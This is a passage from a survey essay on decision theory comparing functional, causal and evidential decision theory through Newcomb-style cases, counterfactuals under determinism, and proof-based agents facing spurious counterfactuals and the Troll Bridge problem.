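Their replacement is a case involving a blackmail letter. The agent's house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true: the house is free of termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Under EDT, she pays, because paying is evidence that the house is free of termites. Backtracking from the act gives the same result, since if she pays, the letter must have been sent, and the predictor sends a letter that will be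 paid only when there are no termites. Under FDT, she refuses, because the output of her decision function affects whether she gets the letter but not whether the house has termites. The case separates the two approaches without requiring an agent who is ignorant of her own desires.

### Supposing away what the agent sees

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. This wording avoids Viger and colleagues' charge of incoherence, because the predictor can be right about a contrary player by leaving the second box empty.

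Suppose that the agent looks and sees the million. Under both CDT and EDT, she should take both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Under FDT, she should take only the box with the million, because she uses her observation to identify which output to vary but does not have to hold the observed fact fixed. She varies what her function returns when the box is full, which the predictor tried to work out before filling it. Let q be the chance that she would take both boxes if she saw that the second was empty.

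- If her function returns "one box", the predictor fills the box 99% of the time and she gets $1,000,000. The other 1% of the time it is empty, and she gets an average of $1,000q. The total is $990,000 + $10q.
- If her function returns "both boxes", the predictor fills the box by mistake 1% of the time and she gets $1,001,000. The other 99% of the time it is empty, and she gets an average of $1,000q. The total is $10,010 + $990q.

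Leaving the thousand is better whatever q is. But in the second calculation, the agent usually doesn't see a full box, so she usually can't take both full boxes. Schwarz uses a blackmail case to point out that FDT can evaluate an act by situations in which nobody performs it. No ordinary conditional about the act works this way, since "if she did it, she would do it" is trivially true. Horgan could keep the Gibbard–Harper formula and reinterpret "would", but FDT requires a supposition about something other than the act.

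Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who would take both boxes rarely see a full box. If an agent knew in advance that she would face this problem, she would want to bind herself to leave the $1,000, and they think that she should act as if she had. They compare her to a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue him only if he will pay $1,000 once they reach the city. Many people think that he should pay on arrival, even though he is safe by then, and his choice has the same structure as hers.

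Schwarz is not persuaded, because an agent who already sees the million gets more by taking both boxes. He describes a man who knows that having a child would make him miserable. The man's father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output had been "don't have a child", the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under FDT, he should therefore have a child, even though he already exists whatever he decides.

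*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives the starkest example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box because a simulation of her chose the right one. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation. MacAskill says that FDT tells her to take the left box, because if her function had returned "left", there would almost certainly have been no bomb. He thinks that when an agent is certain what each act will bring, any plausible theory must recommend the act with the best outcome.

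Abram Demski, who works on decision theories of this kind, replied in the comments that we should judge the choice by the odds before the agent saw the bomb. Someone whose function returns "left" saves $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion, so "left" is the better output unless burning to death is as bad as losing more than $10²⁶. Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who lost a very good bet and now calls it irrational. But unlike the gambler, the agent can still avoid the loss, by taking the right box. The comparison should persuade only someone who already agrees that she should choose as she would have planned to before seeing the bomb.

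Another commenter noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, the prediction didn't depend on how the agent responds to seeing one, so the real agent can take the right-hand box under FDT too.

### When do two things run the same function?

MacAskill's other objections concern the arrow from the decision function to the prediction. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Such a predictor has nothing like a model of the agent's reasoning, so FDT seems to recommend two-boxing, even though MacAskill thinks the case for one-boxing never depended on how the predictor worked. Horgan's argument avoids this difficulty if the predictor's record is good enough, because it relies on the predictor's success rather than its method.

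Demski accepts that FDT may recommend two-boxing against some crude predictors, and doubts that this is a mistake. He adds that a person's nationality might be linked to how they reason. If some Scots choose as they do because of a fairy tale they read as children, supposing a different output for one of them might mean supposing it for the others too.

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which function a physical object computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it displays a minus sign exactly when ours would not. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign has the opposite meaning there, but different functions if it means what it means to us. The same choice of interpretation could decide whether a predictor is running the agent's function, and so how many boxes she should take. Demski replies that we need facts about computation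 anyway, for example to say which organisms can suffer, but he agrees that nobody has a satisfactory account of them. This is a serious gap, because without such an account the graph for FDT may have no definite arrows.

### An impossible supposition

Even with a definite graph, applying FDT involves supposing something mathematically impossible. If a function returns "one box" for a given input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. A conditional about what would follow if it returned "both boxes" is therefore a logical counterfactual, or counterpossible, because its "if" part could not be true. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of such conditionals and call this the "main drawback" of FDT relative to CDT. Pearl showed how to work out causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no similar method for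 logical arrows, so their rule takes the graph as given. Writers on LessWrong have proposed ways to construct counterpossibles.

Yudkowsky and Soares are somewhat reassured that mathematicians reason easily about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. Schwarz draws the opposite lesson. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the false assumption, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. On this reasoning, if FDT had recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would have been empty, but it would also have held a million dollars and a round square. Schwarz also doubts that an agent's probabilities would remain coherent, because she would presumably still be certain of basic arithmetic, and some of what she was certain of would entail that her supposition was false.

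Schwarz suggests that the agent can avoid all this by supposing that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is an ordinary possibility because there could be such agents. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, develops the idea by distinguishing two readings of "if my decision algorithm returned something else". On the first, "my decision algorithm" refers to the function the agent actually has, and the supposition is impossible. On the second, it refers to whichever function she has in the imagined situation, and the supposition is possible because she could have had a different one. Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks that the second reading still gives FDT's usual verdicts about Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus.

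Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar move, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different function. They rejected it because the predictor would still be modelling the function she really has. That objection doesn't apply if she supposes she had the other function all along, since the predictor would then have examined that one. But this looks very much like backtracking only as far as the agent's own make-up and then following ordinary causes forward to the box. It also links her choice to fewer other agents' choices than FDT does. Suppose beings in a distant galaxy have independently arrived at her decision function. If she had had a different function, they would still have theirs, so she could no longer treat their choices as varying with her own.

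Kocurek thinks that the escape fails for an agent who is certain which function she uses and would remain certain even while supposing that it returned something else. The two readings are then equivalent, and she is again supposing something impossible. Few people have this certainty, though Kocurek allows that someone might gain it through years of therapy, a series of brain scans, or becoming convinced of one decision theory. An artificial agent that can read its own source code is a likelier case, and Kocurek notes that FDT's developers had artificial agents in mind from the start. For such agents, he suggests treating the impossible supposition as a change in how they interpret their own terms. An agent would look for interpretations on which "my function returns 'both boxes'" is true, and see what else is true on them. Kocurek says that only some of these interpretations are reasonable,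 depending on the context.

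## What a deterministic agent must suppose when it imagines acting otherwise

A program that knows its own source code seems to suppose something impossible when it imagines a different output. People who believe in determinism have a related problem, even if they know little about how their own minds work. If the laws of nature are deterministic, they and the universe's initial conditions together determine every choice. If an agent in fact keeps her hand down, then any world in which she raises it either breaks an actual law or has different initial conditions.

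Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, treats this as a puzzle. We don't think that the agent's raising her hand would have broken a law of physics or changed how the universe began. But if the laws and the beginning had both stayed the same, everything else would have too, including her choice. Lewis accepted a small miracle, while Cian Dorr, who rejects such miracles, accepts that the past would have been different all the way back, though perhaps only in microscopic ways.

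### Betting on miracles and on the past

Each answer can lead a causal decision theorist into a bad bet. In a case that Gallow adapts from Arif Ahmed, the agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing violates them. Bet A pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet B pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is. She is certain that there will be no miracle, so she should take A. But on Lewis's reading, B looks better whichever bet she is about to take. If she is about to take A, she should expect $10 and think that taking B would have involved a miracle and paid $11. If she is about to take B, she should expect $1 and think that taking A would have involved a miracle and paid nothing.

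The problem remains if we let the past vary. If the bets are about the initial conditions instead of miracles, an agent who is certain what those conditions were has the same reason to bet against them.

Gallow accepts both "no law would have been broken" and "the initial conditions would have been the same", but does not combine them. Like Pearl's "do", Gallow's method changes the act in a causal model and holds fixed everything the act does not influence. The agent's choice of bet does not influence whether there is a miracle, so B would have paid $1. A second model, with the initial conditions in place of the miracle, gives the right answer about the past. By the same method, the agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since her choice does not influence what is inside.

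No single model can include her bet, the miracle and the initial conditions. Gallow requires that the variables in a model can take any combination of values, but given the actual initial conditions and no miracle, she could make only one bet. Theories of causation need some rule like this, or they would imply that playing poker causes people to play cards. But the rule means that Gallow's account doesn't settle what she should do when a bet is about the laws and the initial conditions together. Gallow is unsure, and compares the case to a coin that she could flip but doesn't. By flipping it, she could make it land either heads or tails, but she couldn't choose which. So she may control a combination of facts without controlling either fact alone.

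One of the eleven worries Schwarz raises in a 2023 blog post, *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, is about combining bets. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that wins her $1 if there is no miracle and loses her $1 if there is, and then offers a second bet with the same terms on the initial conditions. On Gallow's account, she should accept both bets, but the account doesn't determine whether she should accept a single bet that always pays the same total as the two together.

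Another of Schwarz's cases is more serious because Gallow's method seems to give a wrong answer. Suppose that the laws contain a constant that could be 0 or 1 and is actually 1. Given the actual initial conditions, a value of 1 leads to a particular war and to the agent not betting that the war never happened. A value of 0 leads to no war and to her making that bet. We can build a model that includes the general form of the laws, the initial conditions and her bet, but leaves out the constant. Schwarz argues that this model passes Gallow's tests. In the model, if she had bet that the war never happened, it would never have happened. Gallow answered several of the worries in the comments and agreed that a theory covering overlapping variables would be worth having, but did not have one.

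### Elga's test

Adam Elga turned the difficulty into a proof in 2022, which Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets out and tries to answer. An agent is confident, but not certain, that a set of deterministic laws D is true. H says that the universe began in one of the ways that, under D, lead to her raising her hand. She faces two problems:

- **The bet on the laws.** Raising her hand wins a prize, say $10, if D is true. Keeping it down wins $10 if D is false.
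- **The Newcomb problem.** She gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever she does. She gets another $1,000 if she keeps her hand down.

Since she is confident of D, it seems she should raise her hand in the first problem. In the second, the state of the early universe takes the place of the prediction, and keeping her hand down corresponds to two-boxing.

To see what the two readings recommend, suppose that she is 95% sure of D, thinks she is as likely to raise her hand as not, and thinks that H is as likely as not if D is false. Her expected winnings are then:

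| | Bet on the laws: hand up | Bet on the laws: hand down | Newcomb: hand up | Newcomb: hand down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed past | $4.75 | $5.25 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Backtracking | $9.50 | $0.50 | $975,000 | $26,000 |

On the fixed-past reading, she two-boxes but also bets against laws she is 95% sure of. She bets against them because either act might be the one that needs a miracle, and a miracle would make D false. On the backtracking reading, she bets sensibly on the laws but one-boxes, because H varies with her choice.

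Elga proved that no other way of supposing an act does better. When the agent supposes that her hand is up, let *a* be the probability that D and H are both true, and *b* the probability that H is true and D is false. When she supposes that her hand is down, let *d* be the probability that H is true and D is false, and *f* the probability that both are false. D can't be true if her hand is up and H is false, or if her hand is down and H is true, so those combinations have probability zero.

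She will raise her hand in the first problem only if a > d + f. She will two-box in the second problem, however small the extra prize, only if she thinks H is no more likely with her hand up than with it down, so a + b ≤ d. Together these give a > d + f ≥ d ≥ a + b ≥ a, which is a contradiction.

### Fusco's reply

Elga's proof assumes that the agent uses the same probabilities in both problems. Fusco replies that the agent can start with the same probabilities and end up with different ones, because deliberating changes what she expects to do and therefore what she thinks the laws predicted.

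In Fusco's example, a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that the agent would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that the agent would take the bus there. If the agent is 75% confident that she will stay, staying is worth $7.50 and taking the bus $3.75. But once she is on the bus and nearly sure of arriving, Secaucus is worth almost $15 and Hoboken almost nothing. Whichever she does, she ends up thinking that she chose well. In Newcomb's problem, however, two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, even as her expectations change. So an agent might become confident that H is true as she raises her hand to bet on the laws, and confident that H is false as she keeps her hand down in the Newcomb problem.

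Fusco adds up the payoffs for an agent who faces both problems at once. In this combined decision, two-boxing no longer dominates unless the extra $1,000 is more than the prize for betting correctly on the laws.

Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different, but the reply seems to need an answer. Suppose the agent has become certain that she will raise her hand to bet on the laws. On the fixed-past reading, keeping it down would have made D false, so keeping it down is worth the full $10 and raising it only $9.50. She should still bet against the laws. Now suppose she has become certain that she will two-box in the Newcomb problem by keeping her hand down. On the backtracking reading, this doesn't justify two-boxing, since raising her hand would still very probably have brought the million. Neither reading gives both answers Fusco wants, even after the probabilities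 have changed.

### Kment's hybrid

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* starts from another of Ahmed's bets. By raising her arm, the agent bets that the past and the laws have determined that she won't raise it. She wins $10 if this is true and loses $1 if it is false. If she keeps her arm down, she bets on the same claim, but wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Holding the truth of the claim fixed, raising her arm is better by $9. But if determinism is true, she is sure to lose $1 by raising her arm and to win $1 by keeping it down.

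Kment concludes that the agent should hold fixed everything her decision does not influence, including the past and the laws, and judge each act on the assumption that these facts allow it. She then never has to ask what would have happened if she had done something they ruled out. If she is certain that her act is predetermined, this gives the same values as EDT, so she should one-box. If she is certain that it isn't, this gives the same values as CDT, so she should two-box. If she is unsure, she should take a weighted average of the two sets of values.

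This apparent compromise strongly favours one-boxing. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is ahead by $979,000 under EDT, while two-boxing is ahead by only $1,000 under CDT. If the weights are the same for both acts, she should one-box once the weight on predetermination exceeds about 0.1%. On Kment's theory, then, people should two-box only if they are almost certain that the past and the laws leave their choices open.

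### How a program can talk itself into $5

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, ask the same question about a program in a deterministic environment: what would happen if it returned an act other than the one it will return? One of their attempts uses formal proofs. The program has descriptions of its own code and its environment. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, tries to prove "if I return this act, I get this outcome" for each act, and returns the first act for which it finds a proof.

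In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the program can't prove that it will exploit the copy, but it can prove that if it cooperates, the copy will too, so it cooperates. If a predictor runs the program's code in Newcomb's problem, the program can prove by the same method that one-boxing brings the million. It keeps its code and the laws of logic fixed and derives what follows from the supposed output.

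The difficulty is that "if" in these proofs is the material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false. If a program choosing between $5 and $10 could prove that it won't take the $10, it could also prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing". Such a statement is called a spurious counterfactual.

A simple program can reach one by reasoning about itself. Suppose it searches for a proof of what each act pays, then takes the act with the higher payoff. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

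1. If the program finds a proof of S first, it takes the $5.
2. S is then true. Its second half is true simply because the program doesn't take the $10.
3. The program can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if S is provable, S is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself.

So a proof of S exists, and a program that finds it first will take the $5.

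Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm avoids this problem when it reasons about itself. If it could prove that it won't perform some act, it could also prove that the act leads to the best outcome. It would then either perform that act, contradicting the first proof, or perform another act that it had proved leads to the best outcome. But the algorithm can fail when it analyses other programs. In one example, the acts High, Medium and Low bring outcomes of 3, 2 and 1, and a program always returns Low. The algorithm can prove that the program never returns Medium, so it can also prove that "if the program returns Medium, the outcome is 3". If it considers Medium before High, it picks Medium as the best act.

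A more general fix is the "chicken rule", under which a program that proves it won't perform an act immediately performs it. The Troll Bridge problem is a case against this rule. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but if the program crosses only because its logic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10. If the program had proved that crossing ends badly, it would cross only because of an inconsistency, so crossing would end badly. By Löb's theorem again, the program can therefore prove that crossing ends badly, and it refuses to cross a bridge that it could have crossed safely.

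### Taylor: the code would have been different

Jessica Taylor, on LessWrong, describes a robot that learns its source code is "A" and then does X. Later it runs A and finds that A returns X. If it still believes it could have done Y, it seems to need a logical counterfactual in which A returns Y. Taylor offers two ways to do without logical counterfactuals.

The first is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. While choosing, the robot doesn't yet know what it will do, so it can ask what follows from each act. It keeps its code fixed, and it one-boxes if it can show that the predictor's forecast must match its output. But this is the proof-based approach again, and it has the same problem with spurious counterfactuals. It also makes the choice hard for anyone else to judge, since an observer with more computing power may already know that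 only one act was possible.

Taylor came to prefer the second option, which she calls policy-dependent source code. If the robot had done Y, its code would have been different, say "B", and it would have seen B when it looked. This is a backtracking counterfactual because the programmers would have written different code, so something earlier would have been different too, perhaps all the way back to the initial conditions. Logic stays fixed, and so does what each piece of code returns. In Newcomb's problem, a robot that took one box instead of two would have had different code. The predictor would have examined that code and filled the box, so the robot should one-box. In the $5-or-$10 case, a proof that A returns "$5" doesn't show what the robot would get if it took the $10, because it would then not be running A. The idea resembles Kocurek's second reading, on which the agent could have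 had a different decision function.

Abram Demski objected in the comments that this approach could lead a program to choose the worse path. Suppose the program has learned from long experience that the left path pays $10 and the right path $5. A program that goes right despite this experience may exist only in a very different world, where the right path might pay $100. The real program could then go right because it imagines that higher payoff. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine the same payoff-maximising code choosing the worse path, though she accepted that her proposal shares a lot with EDT. Another commenter suggested imagining code exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor agreed that this was one version of her idea, and it would keep the imagined world closer to the real one. She later said that policy-dependent source code works less well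 than she had thought.

### Leong: building a consistent world

Chris Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, also wanted every imagined world to be consistent. He objected that causal decision theorists imagine someone who is the kind of person to defect until she "magically" cooperates. He thought that FDT removes some of this inconsistency but still supposes that a function returns something it doesn't. An agent that knows everything about itself can find only one act consistent with what it knows, so he proposed that it set aside the facts that settle its choice. In the $5-or-$10 case, it forgets that it maximises its payoff and considers every strategy of taking the $5 with probability p and the $10 otherwise. These strategies pay $10 − $5p on average, so it should always take the $10.

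Leong later gave up the erasure model but still held that people construct counterfactuals. In *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, he describes a student who reasons that her exam result is already fixed, so she may as well go to the beach. In what Leong calls raw reality, there is only one result, but there is also only one decision, which helps bring about that result. She has a choice only once we add imagined alternatives, and these don't have to share the actual past.

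For Newcomb's problem, Leong keeps the laws of nature fixed and changes the past so that it leads to the supposed choice. We construct this world by working backwards from the choice, but causes within it still come before their effects, so one-boxing requires no backward causation.

Leong is right about that, but it doesn't show that we should edit the past. A world with one of Lewis's small miracles is also logically consistent, and conflicts only with the actual laws. Leong chooses to keep those laws and change the past instead. An agent who always chose this way seems vulnerable to Gallow's bet on the initial conditions. Leong admits that he has no complete theory of counterfactuals. He relies on the intuition that they should describe something that "could have happened".

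### Demski: coherent expectations

Demski thinks it is a mistake to look for the objectively correct counterfactuals, so his own proposal doesn't begin by choosing which part of the world to hold fixed. He compares the problem to probability theory, which made progress by setting out when beliefs are coherent without saying which beliefs are correct. One minimal rule is that if the agent performs an act, what it expected from that act must match what happens. That rule alone permits two-boxing, because someone who always takes both boxes never tests her belief that if she had taken only one box, it would have been empty.

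Demski argues for a stronger rule, that what an agent thinks *would* happen if it one-boxed should equal what it expects *given* that it one-boxes. He argues that if an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. In Newcomb's problem, the rule gives the same values as EDT, so the agent one-boxes.

But an agent that calculates its counterfactuals from its conditional expectations fails the Troll Bridge problem. Demski proposes keeping the two separate, so that they agree in real situations but can differ inside a hypothetical argument. The troll argument depends on the assumption that the agent would not cross if it had proved that crossing ends badly. Under Demski's proposal, the agent might still think that crossing would go well, and cross. The argument then fails, so there is no proof that crossing is bad,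 and the two kinds of expectation can agree.

Demski has not yet built a system that works this way. He hopes to find rules under which an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations converge as it learns, without forcing them to be equal at every step.
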